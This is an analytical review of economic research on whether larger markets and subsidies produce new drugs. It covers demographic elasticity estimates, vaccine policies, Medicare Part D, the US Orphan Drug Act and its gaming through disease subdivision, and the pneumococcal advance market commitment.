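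Acemoglu and Linn attribute the surprisingly large response, about 4 per cent more new drugs for 1 per cent more potential customers, to actual markets growing faster than potential ones. According to a survey of doctors, drug use between 1980 and 2000 grew by about 4 per cent for every 1 per cent of growth in the potential market, because use per person also rose in the growing categories. Dividing their estimates of the drug response by four gives roughly 0.9 to 1.4 per cent more new drugs for each 1 per cent of actual market growth, close to the proportional response their model predicts.

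That conversion is uncertain because anything from about 1 to 7 would fit the data, not only the figure of 4. People may also have used more drugs partly because better ones had arrived, in which case innovation caused some of the market's growth.

The basic finding holds after controlling for federal research funding, years of life lost to the relevant diseases and earlier trends in approvals. But without antibiotics, which the young use most, the estimate for non-generic drugs falls to 1.7 and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The estimate also becomes very imprecise if each broad class of drugs can follow its own steady trend, because ageing is also slow and steady (a simpler linear version of the test holds up better). So if antibiotic research slowed for scientific reasons while the young happened to be a shrinking share of the population, the method would wrongly attribute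 part of the slowdown to demography.

The figures above compare drug categories with one another, so they measure the direction of research. In a footnote, Acemoglu and Linn report that the elasticity fell to 0.22 for non-generic drugs and 0.41 for new molecular entities when they removed the adjustment for changes common to all drugs. They warn that many other things changed over those thirty years, so these estimates don't cleanly measure how total research responds to the total market. Still, the drop is what we would expect if companies shift money between categories much more readily than they expand research overall.

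### Why another estimate is seventeen times lower

Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014), in *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, also used demographic change and estimated an average elasticity of 0.23 across drug classes. They had sales figures for branded drugs in 14 countries from 1997 to 2007, and they counted the new chemical entities (drugs with a new active ingredient) that reached the market in any of those countries. To isolate outside changes in demand, they used population, national income and deaths from the diseases each class treats. When they assumed that all classes respond equally, they got 0.10. Estimates across their specifications ranged from 0.03 to 0.32.

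An elasticity of 0.23 means that a class of drugs needs about $2.5 billion of extra revenue to attract one more new compound. This is discounted revenue over the life of a drug, equivalent to about $200 million a year for 20 years. Much of the extra revenue goes to drugs that companies would have developed anyway.

Dubois and colleagues find the $2.5 billion plausible. Developing a drug costs $800 million to $1 billion, and production and marketing take about half of revenue, so a drug has to earn $1.6 billion to $2 billion to break even. But the $2.5 billion is the extra revenue a whole class needs for each additional drug, not the revenue a single drug has to earn. In their formula, it equals the average revenue per new drug divided by the elasticity. This implies an average of roughly $0.6 billion, which is too little to cover the cost of development. Revenue and costs may be discounted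 differently in the two figures, but as it stands the comparison does little to support the elasticity estimate.

Most of the gap between 3.8 and 0.23 comes from how the market is defined. Acemoglu and Linn measure potential demand, and a 1 per cent rise in it goes with a rise of about 4 per cent in actual use. Dubois and colleagues measure the revenue that each generation of new drugs earns over its lifetime. Converting the 3.8 to refer to actual markets gives a figure near 1, which reduces the ratio between the two estimates from about seventeen to about four. Dubois and colleagues object that an elasticity of 4 would mean that innovation gets cheaper as the amount of it grows, which hardly describes the modern drug industry. This objection is fair against the unconverted figure but much weaker against the converted one.

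Country coverage is a less convincing explanation. In *The Elasticity of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, a review of this literature, Filson, Van Nuys and colleagues (2025) note that profit margins are much higher in the United States, which accounts for about 40 per cent of the revenue in the data. They reason that if only American revenue mattered to companies, an elasticity of 0.23 for world revenue would become 0.58 for American revenue. This seems to be a mistake. If revenue grows by 1 per cent everywhere and companies care only about the American part, they are responding to a 1 per cent rise in American revenue, so the elasticity is still 0.23. If they care about every dollar equally, a 1 per cent rise in American revenue raises world revenue by only 0.4 per cent, so the elasticity for American revenue is about 0.09. Acemoglu and Linn also tried a market measure that included Western Europe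 and Japan, and their estimates hardly changed.

The choice of which drugs to count also matters little, since non-generic drugs and new molecular entities responded about equally in the American data. The two studies have similar time horizons too, because both follow slow changes that companies can foresee.

The quality of the revenue data may matter more. Dubois and colleagues observed 11 years of sales but needed about 20 for each drug, so they estimated the missing years from the typical life cycle of drugs in the same class. Filson and colleagues point out that errors in this step could push the estimated elasticity towards zero. The later period may also matter, if easy discoveries had become scarcer by then. Nobody has established how much of the remaining gap each factor explains.

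Dubois and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect a response that is less than proportional. Imagine patients spread evenly around a circle, with competing drugs at equal distances, so that each patient prefers the nearest drug. Let m be the number of patients, t the cost to a patient of a poor match, and K the cost of developing a drug. If companies enter until the last one just breaks even, the number of drugs grows in proportion to

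√(mt / K)

If four times as many patients attract only twice as many drugs because competition halves the price, revenue (patients times price) also doubles. So competition can explain why the number of drugs grows more slowly than the number of patients, but not why it grows more slowly than revenue. The elasticity with respect to revenue can be 0.23 only if drugs become more expensive to develop as the market grows. That could happen because companies spend more on improving each drug or because they run out of drugs that are easy to develop, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

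### Vaccines that companies had on the shelf

Sudden policy changes give clearer evidence than ageing does of which stage of research responds. Amy Finkelstein, in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), studied three American decisions that made certain vaccines more profitable. In 1986 the government set up a fund that protected the makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover the full cost of flu vaccination. These decisions are useful as natural experiments because officials wanted more people to take the existing vaccines and weren't reacting to progress in the laboratory.

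Finkelstein compared vaccines for six diseases or disease groups that the policies affected with vaccines for 26 other diseases. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added another 1.2 to 1.3 a year. The increase began about a year after each policy and lasted until the data end in 1999. Trials for the other diseases kept rising, so there is no sign that companies diverted money from them.

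Vaccine approvals did not change in the first six years, but then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each affected disease. About a quarter to a third of the additional trials therefore led to a vaccine, which is not clearly lower than the usual 40 per cent.

She found no clear response at earlier stages of research, as measured by animal tests and patents. Trials increased quickly, and a vaccine takes more than a year to invent, so companies must already have had candidates that were scientifically ready but not worth the cost of a trial. People in the industry told her that companies routinely shelve vaccine projects after animal tests if they don't look profitable. In the first three years, almost all the extra trials came from firms that already sold vaccines and were therefore likely to have such candidates. Newer firms accounted for more of the increase later.

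Although patents showed no clear response, the data don't rule out a large one. Companies filed an estimated 0.2 extra patents a year per disease, compared with an average of 0.27, but the estimate is too imprecise to show whether the increase is real.

Each additional dollar of expected yearly revenue led companies to spend about 6 cents a year more on research, counting only the cost of trials. The result is hard to express as an elasticity. Infant vaccination against hepatitis B rose from almost nothing to 90 per cent, while trials rose from 1.25 to 3.25 a year. Flu vaccination among older people rose by at most 15 percentage points, while trials rose from none to three a year. Using a midpoint formula, Filson and colleagues get elasticities of 0.44 for hepatitis B and 14.33 for flu, but they draw no conclusions from either number. The flu figure is high partly because companies had expected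 the policy to raise vaccination far more than it did. Inventors respond to the market they expect, so a promise of demand that they believe can increase research even if the demand never appears.

### Medicare starts paying for prescriptions

In 2003 Congress passed Medicare Part D, which has subsidised prescription drug insurance for older Americans since 2006. It greatly increased demand for Alzheimer's drugs but hardly affected the market for contraceptives. Blume-Kohout and Sood (2013) used such differences to compare 49 classes of drugs. They report, in excerpts reproduced by the blog Healthcare Economist, that the number of drugs entering phase I trials, the first tests in humans, was 27 per cent above its earlier trend in 2004 and 2005, before the insurance began. It was about 34 per cent above trend in 2006 and 2007 and a little over 50 per cent above from 2008 to 2010. New approvals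 also rose from 2008, with an elasticity of about 2.8.

A drug usually takes 10 to 15 years to get from the first research to approval, so the drugs behind the 2.8 must have existed in some form when Congress passed the law. The programme can't have prompted the original discoveries, but it may have led companies to finish projects they would otherwise have dropped, or to finish them sooner.

In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) used scientific publications sorted by disease to look for an effect on those discoveries. They found no causal effect of market size on biomedical research in the decade after Part D began, though they found limited evidence that company scientists doing applied work responded. Together with the vaccine results, this suggests that demand mostly affects which candidates companies take into trials.

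The number of newly insured people is also a poor guide to how much more drug companies can earn. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, covers about 70 million Americans. Garthwaite, Sachs and Stern (2021), in *Which Markets (Don't) Drive Pharmaceutical Innovation*, found no increase in drug research when states expanded it. A plausible reason is that Medicaid pays low prices for drugs.

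### The range that economists now defend

The elasticity became a political issue in 2022, when Congress allowed Medicare to negotiate the prices of some drugs. Filson and colleagues argue that the typical long-run elasticity for American revenue lies between 0.25 and 1.5, which means that a lasting 10 per cent fall in revenue would reduce the number of new drugs by 2.5 to 15 per cent. Besides studies of actual markets, they rely on three computer models of how companies decide which drugs to develop. Abbott and Vernon built one in 2007 and Filson built another in 2012. The third, which Adams described in 2021, belongs to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the effects of legislation for Congress.

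| Source | What changes | What it counts | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Linn | Ageing and incomes, 1970–2000 | New molecular entities | 3.5 to 5.8 for the potential market, about 0.9 to 1.4 for the actual one |
| Dubois and colleagues | Population, deaths and income, 14 countries | New chemical entities | 0.23 for world revenue |
| Blume-Kohout and Sood | Medicare drug insurance | New approvals from 2008 | About 2.8 |
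| Abbott and Vernon | Simulated price cuts | Phase I trials | About 0.6 for small cuts, 1.4 for large ones |
| Filson | Simulated growth in patients | New drugs | About 1 in the long run |
| CBO | Simulated fall in profits | New drugs | About 0.45 for profits |

The 2.8 lies well outside the range because Filson and colleagues treat it as a short-run response, based on Filson's own model. In one simulation, when every country abolishes price controls, the number of research programmes almost triples at first, then settles at about 50 per cent above its old level. Companies rush to start programmes, and the prospect of so many competitors discourages others from following.

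Popp found the reverse in energy, where the long-run response was several times the short-run one. Both findings can be right, because Popp assumed that inventors learn only gradually whether a price rise will last, while the companies in Filson's model recognise a permanent change at once. But so far only a simulation has shown the response fading in medicine, which is a weak reason to discount the Part D estimate. A better reason to be cautious about that estimate is that the approvals came too soon to reflect new research.

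In the CBO's model, a policy that cuts the industry's expected profits by 18 per cent leads to 8 per cent fewer new drugs a year by the third decade, an elasticity of about 0.45. Filson and colleagues think this elasticity is too low. They object that the model lets companies cancel clinical trials but assumes that laboratories keep supplying as many drug candidates as before. They also object that the simulated policy affects only companies already expecting a drug in the most profitable fifth, although companies with a small chance of developing one would also lose.

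The second objection is strong, but the first depends on how much early research responds to revenue, and neither Finkelstein nor Byrski and colleagues could detect much of a response. The CBO's figure falls inside the range that its critics defend, so the dispute is about where in that range the true value lies. The difference matters because, at a constant elasticity, an 18 per cent fall in revenue would reduce the number of new drugs by about 5 per cent at the bottom of the range and about 26 per cent at the top.

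Drug companies have an interest in high estimates, which suggest that price cuts would lead to a larger drop in new drugs. The review was funded by the USC Schaeffer Center, a health policy institute where three of the four reviewers work and which lists its own supporters in its annual reports. Dubois and colleagues disclose that the drug company Pfizer supported their research institute in Toulouse, though their estimate is the lowest in the table and so the least favorable to drug companies.

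Both ends of the range are uncertain. At the bottom, Filson and colleagues put Dubois and colleagues' estimate at 0.23 to 0.58 for American revenue, but by the arithmetic above it should be 0.09 to 0.23. The top depends on Acemoglu and Linn's uncertain conversion and on simulations of large price cuts. A value somewhat below 1 seems the most reasonable guess for the long run, though the evidence does not rule out a much smaller one.

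### How many of the added drugs are new?

Between 1970 and 2000 the FDA approved 2,203 non-generic drugs in Acemoglu and Linn's categories, but only 442 were new molecular entities. The others included new forms of existing drugs and new uses for them. Approvals in both groups rose by about the same percentage when the market grew, so only about one in five of the extra non-generic drugs in a larger market would contain a new active ingredient.

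A new ingredient does not guarantee a new kind of treatment either. Dranove, Garthwaite and Hermosilla (2014) found that Part D increased the development of biotechnology products for diseases of the elderly, but mostly for diseases that already had several treatments. They found no increase in products for rare diseases, which have their own subsidies, or in products that the FDA had selected for faster review. They conclude that modest changes in demand may do little to encourage development of the drugs that would help patients most.

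About a third to two-fifths of the additional vaccine trials tested a vaccine against a single disease. Finkelstein regards these vaccines as a greater technical advance than those in the remaining trials, which combined several vaccines in one. For hepatitis B, good vaccines already existed and nearly all infants were going to receive them, so she classes the extra research as business stealing, in which companies spend money to win customers from one another. The waste was about $20 million a year, compared with more than $7 billion a year in health benefits from the vaccinations.

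Flu was different, because the existing vaccine was only 58 per cent effective. In 2003 the FDA approved the first new flu vaccine since 1978, a nasal spray that was 85 per cent effective in healthy adults. Finkelstein values this improvement at $4.3 billion a year or more, which exceeds her highest estimate of what the policy achieved by getting more people vaccinated. Her figure depends on the assumptions that the 1993 policy caused an approval ten years later and that the FDA would go on to approve the spray for the elderly, which it had not yet done when she wrote.

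Similar drugs still have value. Dubois and colleagues note that drugs in the same class often differ in their side effects and in which patients they help, and competition between them lowers prices. But a count of new drugs overstates what a larger market does for health, because the first effective treatment for a disease usually brings a much greater benefit than the fifth.

### When the science isn't ready

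The biotechnology company Ardea found by accident that an AIDS drug it was developing might work against gout, according to a 2009 *New York Times* story that Dubois and colleagues quote. Gout was becoming more common as Americans grew older and heavier, and Ardea shifted its focus to the disease in the hope of a billion dollars in yearly sales. The size of the market determined what Ardea did with its discovery but did not prompt the discovery itself.

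Rake (2012) found that the number of new drugs rises with both market size and technological opportunity. It is less clear how the two interact. Where the science is difficult, a larger market may mostly produce more expensive failures. But in Filson's model, difficult fields are the most sensitive to lower rewards because they attract few projects to begin with. A price cut that would leave some projects running in a crowded field can end research in a difficult one. Withdrawing money could therefore empty a difficult field more easily than adding money could build it up.

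The evidence that early research does not respond to market size is not conclusive. Acemoglu and Linn found a weak link between patents and market size when they looked at the American market alone. When they used the combined population of the United States, Western Europe and Japan, patents responded strongly to market size five and ten years ahead, with elasticities of 3.5 and 5.0. They call the weaker American results a puzzle. Early research may respond only to changes that companies can foresee a decade or more in advance. Companies can foresee the ageing of a population that far ahead, but not a new insurance programme, which a later Congress could also repeal before a drug begun today reaches the market.

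## What did subsidies for rare-disease drugs achieve?

The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 subsidises companies that develop drugs for diseases with few patients. Companies had sometimes left promising compounds for these diseases untested, or "orphaned", because sales would not cover the cost of clinical trials. The Act increased research on rare diseases, but by much less than the number of approved drugs suggests. Companies also collected part of the subsidy by dividing common diseases into rare ones.

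### What the Act pays for

The main incentive is a tax credit on the cost of clinical trials, which was 50 per cent until a 2017 law reduced it to 25 per cent. A credit comes off the tax bill itself, so before the reduction the government in effect paid half of a profitable company's trial costs. *The Orphan Drug Act at 35* (Bagley, Berger and colleagues, 2019) puts the credits claimed in 2017 at $2.3 billion. The Act also funds a dozen or so research grants a year.

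These are push incentives. The pull incentive is seven years of exclusive marketing, during which the FDA may not approve another company's version of the same drug for the same disease. It adds little protection for most drugs because their patents last longer. Seoane-Vazquez, Rodriguez-Monguio and colleagues estimated in *Incentives for orphan drug research and development in the United States* (2008) that the exclusivity lengthened the protection of new orphan drugs by only 0.8 years on average, to 11.7 years. It matters more for the roughly one-third of these drugs that had no listed patent.

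At first, a company could qualify only by showing that American sales would not cover the cost of developing the drug. This was hard and expensive to prove, and the FDA granted orphan status only once in 1983. The next year Congress added a simpler test, which counts any disease with fewer than 200,000 American patients as rare. A government inspector later called this number "an arbitrary ceiling", based on estimates of how many people had narcolepsy and multiple sclerosis.

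### How much of the rise came from the law?

Counting only new drugs, approvals for rare diseases rose less than threefold after the Act, from about 3.5 a year to about 9. The earlier rate comes from an estimate, cited by Seoane-Vazquez and colleagues, that 58 new drugs approved between 1967 and 1983 would have qualified for orphan status. For the later rate, Miller and Lanthier (2018), in *Investigating the landscape of US orphan product approvals*, counted 326 orphan drugs with a new active ingredient from 1983 to 2017. Supporters of the Act usually cite a much larger rise, from 10 approvals in the decade before 1983 to 274 between 2006 and 2015. That comparison is less fair because the 274 includes new uses of existing drugs and the 10 is probably too low.

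Even that increase has other possible causes. Companies were spending more on research in general, the biotechnology industry was growing, and the FDA was reviewing drugs faster. Before Congress passed the Act, the FDA already had 15 commitments from companies to apply for approval of orphan drugs.

Isolating the law's effect requires a comparison with similar diseases that it did not cover. Yin (2006), in *Do Market Incentives Generate Innovation or Balkanization?*, started from a list of 1,177 uncommon diseases that a non-profit organisation published soon after the Act. Of these, 1,023 always had fewer than 200,000 patients and 148 always had more. Yin used trade directories to count the new clinical trials for each disease from 1981 to 1994.

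Before 1984, companies started about 11 trials a year for the rare diseases and 19 for the others. From 1984 on, the averages were 72 and 70. Trials for rare diseases therefore rose by a factor of 6.4, but trials for the unsubsidised diseases also rose, by a factor of 3.6. Dividing 6.4 by 3.6 suggests that the law raised the number of trials for rare diseases by a little over three quarters. Yin's statistical model puts the increase at 68 per cent. (Some of the growth in both groups may not be real, since one of the directories got thicker every year until 1991.)

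The 68 per cent could be too high. Trials for rare diseases had already risen from 7 in 1981 to 16 in 1983, while trials for the comparison diseases rose from 15 to 24, so the rare diseases may have been catching up before the law took effect. Companies may also have moved money to rare diseases from slightly more common ones, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. The comparison diseases had 22 new trials in 1984 and 26 in 1985, which shows no obvious sign of such a shift, but they might have had more without the Act.

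### A lasting rise for some diseases, a burst for the rest

Yin also grouped the rare diseases by number of patients. For each group, the table shows his estimate of the ratio of actual trials to the number there would have been without the Act.

| American patients | First three years | Years four to six | Year seven onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100,000 to 200,000 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

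For the rarest diseases, the later estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Yin concludes that companies took shelved compounds into trials once the credit made this worthwhile, much as vaccine makers did in Finkelstein's study, and then had few new compounds to test. For the more common rare diseases, the increase lasted. *Market incentives and pharmaceutical innovation* (Yin 2008), the published version of this part of the work, reports the same pattern.

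Yin's draft estimates imply that the nine diseases in the larger group gained about 36 trials over 11 years, or four each. The other 1,014 diseases gained about 117 in total, or roughly one for every nine diseases. But nine diseases is a small sample, and Yin could not rule out statistically that the two groups responded equally.

The pattern makes economic sense, because a tax credit lowers costs but doesn't raise revenue. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to develop, including $70 million for clinical trials. A 50 per cent credit on the trials reduces the company's cost to $65 million. If the company expects $80 million in revenue, the credit makes the drug worth developing. If the disease has only a few thousand patients and the company expects $10 million, even a credit for the full cost of the trials would leave it $20 million short. Exclusive marketing rights don't solve this problem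 either, since a monopoly over very few patients may still earn very little.

Later data fit this explanation. *R&D and market size* (Gamba, Magazzini and Pertile, 2021) finds that the incentives may have contributed substantially to a widening gap between the more and less common orphan diseases. In the paper's 2019 version, the difference in predicted orphan designations between the most and least common classes was 5.6 times larger after 2008 than in 1983. The FDA grants a designation when it decides that a drug qualifies for the incentives, well before approval, so these figures measure companies' interest better than their success. The gap could also have widened because scientists learned more about the more common diseases.

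### Dividing common diseases into rare ones

Parkinson's disease is far too common to count as rare, but the FDA granted a drug called Spheramine orphan status for the disease's late stages, which affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. By June 2003, 40 per cent of all orphan designations were for subdivisions of diseases on Yin's list.

Some subdivisions are medically sound, because a drug may work only at one stage of a disease or in patients with one genetic variant. In other cases, the company may expect the drug to help everyone with the disease but seek approval for a small group solely to get the credit. Doctors may legally prescribe an approved drug for other conditions (off-label use), so the company can still sell it to the remaining patients. Yin calls this strategy balkanisation. He could not observe what companies intended, so he looked for patterns that would appear if they were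 pursuing subsidies but not if they were simply targeting drugs better.

Yin found that the share of trials devoted to subdivisions of diseases rose steeply at around 200,000 patients and declined steadily above 500,000. A company gains nothing by dividing a disease that is already rare, but it has a strong reason to divide one with 300,000 patients. The reason is weaker for a disease with millions of patients, because companies may not advertise off-label uses and the lost sales can exceed the value of the credit. If companies were only looking for real subtypes, we would instead expect more subdivision in larger diseases, where rare subtypes are easier to find.

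Six diseases outgrew the threshold during the period, including AIDS and multiple sclerosis, which was one of the two diseases used to set the threshold. After a disease lost its orphan status, new trials for the disease as a whole fell by about 30 per cent, while trials for subdivisions that still qualified nearly quadrupled. The size of that increase is uncertain because only three of the six diseases had any trials for subdivisions.

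Prescription data also support Yin's interpretation. In 2002, doctors prescribed orphan drugs for subdivisions of common diseases about 3.2 times as often as drugs for traditional rare diseases with the same number of eligible patients. The drugs for subdivisions of common diseases were also less original, being 33 percentage points less likely to contain a new active ingredient. Orphan drugs for subdivisions of rare diseases, which companies had no need to subdivide to qualify for the subsidies, were as original as the rest.

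In the 2006 draft, Yin attributed about a quarter of the trials that the Act generated to balkanisation. Most of these were additional trials, but the drugs' real markets were too large to deserve a subsidy. The rest, about 10 per cent of all the trials generated, were trials that companies would have run anyway and had relabelled. That estimate comes entirely from the six diseases that outgrew the threshold.

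*R&D policy, agency costs and innovation in personalized medicine* (Yin 2009), the published version of this part, revised the figures. Drugs for subdivisions of common diseases account for half of the total response to the Act. That half includes drugs that target a real subtype, so it is not a correction of the earlier figure of a quarter. Ten per cent of the half, or about 5 per cent of the total, would have happened without the Act, so relabelling was a small part of the response, and Yin calls the inefficiency modest. Much more of it was real research that companies had fitted to the legal definition of a rare disease.

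### Would companies develop these drugs anyway?

Bagley and colleagues argue that the Orphan Drug Act now often subsidises drugs that would reach the market without it. In 2015 the median orphan drug cost nearly $100,000 a year, almost 20 times as much as the median drug for other diseases. The cystic fibrosis drug Kalydeco earned its maker $700 million in 2016, although only 4 to 5 per cent of patients with this rare disease have the mutation it targets. Only 27 per cent of orphan drugs face generic competition, compared with 50 per cent of other drugs, so many companies can keep charging high prices after their patents and exclusive rights expire.

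Companies can also obtain orphan status for new uses of successful products. Humira, the best-selling drug in the United States in 2017, was first sold for rheumatoid arthritis, a common disease, and later received four orphan approvals. Bagley and colleagues used insurance records to check whether these approvals changed how doctors used it. Spending on Humira for juvenile arthritis and for Crohn's disease in children hardly changed, perhaps because doctors were already prescribing it for those conditions. For hidradenitis suppurativa, a painful skin disease, spending rose from $1.75 million in the year before approval to over $10 million in the year after. Doctors seem to have learned something useful from the new trials for that disease, though the company might have run them without a subsidy.

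High prices make the subsidy less necessary, but they don't show how many drugs would exist without it. The average price of orphan drugs is high partly because companies avoid rare diseases for which nobody would pay a high price. Bagley and colleagues accept that there would be fewer orphan drugs without the Act. Yang (2022) tested the tax credit's effect directly in a master's thesis, *The Association Between the Orphan Drug Tax Credit Reduction*, using the 2017 reduction of the credit. Fewer orphan drugs were in development after the cut than the comparison predicted, but the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

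Defenders of the Act point to the range and value of the drugs. Miller and Lanthier, who work at the FDA, counted 667 orphan approvals by 2017, including new uses and new forms of existing drugs. Cancer's share grew from 11 per cent in the 1980s to 44 per cent in the 2010s, but approvals for other types of disease also increased. In every decade for which they had data, about two-thirds of orphan approvals received priority review, the FDA's faster track for drugs that may significantly improve on existing treatments.

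This is good evidence that the additional approvals aren't mostly trivial. But a valuable drug may also be profitable enough to need no subsidy, so the evidence doesn't rebut Bagley and colleagues' argument. Miller and Lanthier acknowledge that the growth in cancer drugs may be a by-product of advances in cancer research. In their data, new uses of existing drugs also rose from 19 per cent of orphan approvals to 47 per cent, and Bagley and colleagues consider subsidies for such uses the most likely to be excessive. The Act probably still matters for drugs with modest expected sales, but nobody has reliably measured their share of today's orphan drugs.

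### Half of all new drugs, with weaker evidence

Orphan drugs made up about half of the novel drugs that the FDA approved between 2016 and 2023 (185 of 368). According to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*, the share was also half in 2025 (23 of 46).

The evidence for these drugs is weaker than for other drugs. *Evidence available and used by the Food and Drug Administration* (2025) compares the trials of orphan drugs and other drugs approved from 2016 to 2023. The FDA relied on an average of 1.5 studies per orphan drug and 2.4 per other drug, and approved 128 of the 185 orphan drugs on a single study. For the average orphan drug, 34 per cent of the registered studies randomly assigned patients to treatments, compared with 63 per cent for other drugs. Half of the orphan drug studies had 65 or fewer participants.

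Small trials are hard to avoid when a disease has few patients, and orphan drugs did not receive more safety warnings after approval than other drugs. The weaker evidence from small trials is more worrying when a company tests a drug on a small group and then sells it to a much larger one.

### What happens at the boundary

The 2022 law that allows Medicare to negotiate drug prices made orphan status even more valuable. It exempted orphan drugs, but only if they were designated for a single rare disease and approved for nothing else. According to *The Inflation Reduction Act and Drug Development* (2025), Medicare's administrators took this to mean that a drug lost its exemption once it was designated for a second rare disease, even if the FDA had not yet approved it for that disease. Chambers, Clifford and colleagues (2023) warned in *Follow-On Indications for Orphan Drugs Related to the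 Inflation Reduction Act* that companies would have less reason to look for further uses of their orphan drugs.

Congress widened the exemption in July 2025 in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. From 2028, a drug approved only for rare diseases stays exempt, however many it treats. If it is later approved for a common disease, the waiting period before Medicare can negotiate its price starts from that approval. It is too early to measure the effect on research. The change removes the penalty for studying a second rare disease, but it gives a company whose orphan drug also works in a common disease a reason to delay seeking approval for that use, or to leave it to off-label prescribing.

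The original 1983 test was closer to the purpose of the Act because it was based on whether a drug would be unprofitable, but it was too hard to use. Counting patients is easy, but companies can design their applications to fit the patient limit, and the limit doesn't adjust when prices rise. Bagley and colleagues suggest testing profitability again and recovering the tax credit if a drug sells better than its maker forecast. Japan already makes companies repay research subsidies on orphan drugs with annual sales above 100 million yen. Yin proposes charging companies a fee once off-label sales reach a certain level, though he notes that this would discourage them from finding real new uses.

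These remedies rely on sales data, which show a drug's actual market regardless of its label. Regulators trying to deter hazardous research may have no comparable data to identify projects that researchers have relabelled or altered just enough to escape the rule.

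## Do prizes and purchase guarantees call forth inventions that would not otherwise exist?

The Orphan Drug Act mostly pays for research whether or not it produces a drug. Prizes and purchase guarantees pay only for results, so the sponsor doesn't have to guess which laboratory will succeed. Purchase guarantees have probably helped get nearly finished vaccines to patients sooner, but there is little evidence that they have produced inventions nobody would otherwise have made. Prizes attract competitors and seem to increase research in the fields they honour, though medals and publicity may matter more than the money.

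### Why the buyer has to commit first

Suppose a company would have to spend $500 million to develop a vaccine for poor countries and build a factory, after which each dose costs $3 to make. A donor says it will pay $7 a dose. Once the factory is running, the $500 million is spent and can't be recovered, so the donor can offer $3.10 instead, knowing the company will do better to accept than to refuse. A company that foresees this won't invest in the first place. Economists call this the hold-up problem. It is severe for vaccines because governments come under political pressure to force the price down once a vaccine exists.

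An advance market commitment addresses the problem by binding the donor before the company invests. Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed it in 2004 for diseases such as malaria, which mainly affect countries that can't pay much for vaccines. As Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) explain in *Advance Market Commitments*, donors reward the research by promising to top up the price of a vaccine that meets a stated standard. In return, the company agrees to sell the vaccine at close to the cost of production, which keeps it affordable, and to keep supplying it for years after the top-up runs out.

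A price top-up on its own can encourage a company to build too small a factory. Snyder, Begor and Berndt (2011), in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, modelled a single manufacturer facing a $1.5 billion fund that adds $3.50 to the price of each dose, enough for about 429 million doses. A company making 200 million doses a year would use up the fund in a little over two years. A company making 55 million a year would collect the same sum within eight years and spend far less on construction, so the manufacturer in the model chose the smaller capacity.

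When the donors limited the company's share of the fund to the share it supplied of the 200 million doses they wanted each year, the company chose to make all 200 million. But the limit also made the offer less attractive, so when capacity was two and a half times as expensive, the company supplied nothing with the limit and 32 million doses a year without it.

### The pneumococcal pilot

In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Gavi, an international alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries, supervised the programme. In March 2010 the drug companies GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each agreed to supply 30 million doses a year for ten years. That was 15 per cent of the 200 million doses a year Gavi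 wanted, so each company could earn up to 15 per cent of the fund, or $225 million. They received $7 for each of the first doses, a capped price of $3.50 plus a $3.50 top-up from the fund. At full supply, the top-up would last a little over two years. If Gavi bought everything on offer, each company would average about $4.25 a dose over the whole contract.

According to Snyder and colleagues, Gavi guaranteed to buy only 20 per cent of GSK's committed supply in the first year, 15 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. The commitment therefore fixed the price much more firmly than the quantity, and the companies carried most of the risk that countries would order less than Gavi had forecast.

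By 2016 the vaccine had reached 60 of the 73 eligible countries. By 2018 nearly half of the children in those countries were receiving the full course, a higher share than in the rest of the world. The Serum Institute of India qualified for the programme with a cheaper vaccine in 2019. Kremer and colleagues report three vaccines, more than 150 million children immunised and an estimated 700,000 lives saved.

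These figures measure the vaccines' effect and don't show how much of it the commitment caused. Two of the three vaccines were already in late development in 2003, when a working group began examining the idea. The drug company Wyeth, which Pfizer later bought, was already selling an earlier version in rich countries. In 2009 GSK opened a $411 million plant in Singapore that could make 300 million doses a year, ten times its first commitment to Gavi. It must have spent most of that money before it signed the 2010 contract, though the 2007 pledge may have influenced its plans.

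The Serum Institute's vaccine is a better candidate for an invention prompted by the commitment. Gavi had held back part of the fund for later suppliers, which Kremer and colleagues think may have encouraged the Serum Institute to enter. But the vaccine arrived 12 years after the pledge and had also received substantial push funding. In the pilot's final evaluation, published by Gavi, evaluators found no evidence that the commitment had accelerated research on new vaccines. They did credit it with encouraging manufacturers to put several doses in one vial, which lowered costs and helped expand supply.

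### Did the commitment speed up the roll-out?

The case for an effect on supply is stronger. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. Gavi supported purchases of both over a similar period, but only the pneumococcal vaccine had an advance market commitment. Coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine, and shortages of the pneumococcal vaccine were less severe.

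They calculate that if the pneumococcal vaccine had caught up as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine did, it would have reached 67 million fewer infants. If lives saved are proportional to children immunised, the faster roll-out would account for roughly 300,000 of the 700,000 lives saved.

One comparison vaccine is weak evidence for such a large effect. Pneumococcal disease was the leading vaccine-preventable killer of young children, so countries had good reason to want this vaccine anyway. An earlier evaluation, also published by Gavi, lists other programmes that promoted it at the same time and concludes that the results can't be attributed to the commitment alone. Kremer and colleagues were also judging a programme they had helped to design. The evaluation of the completed pilot used three comparison vaccines, including rotavirus, and also concluded that the commitment had probably raised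 coverage, although significant shortages still occurred in its first three or four years.

Even if the commitment caused the whole difference, the comparison doesn't show that a binding promise works better than other ways of spending the same money. Donors put an extra $1.5 billion toward the pneumococcal vaccine but not the rotavirus vaccine. They might have achieved as much by paying for factories directly.

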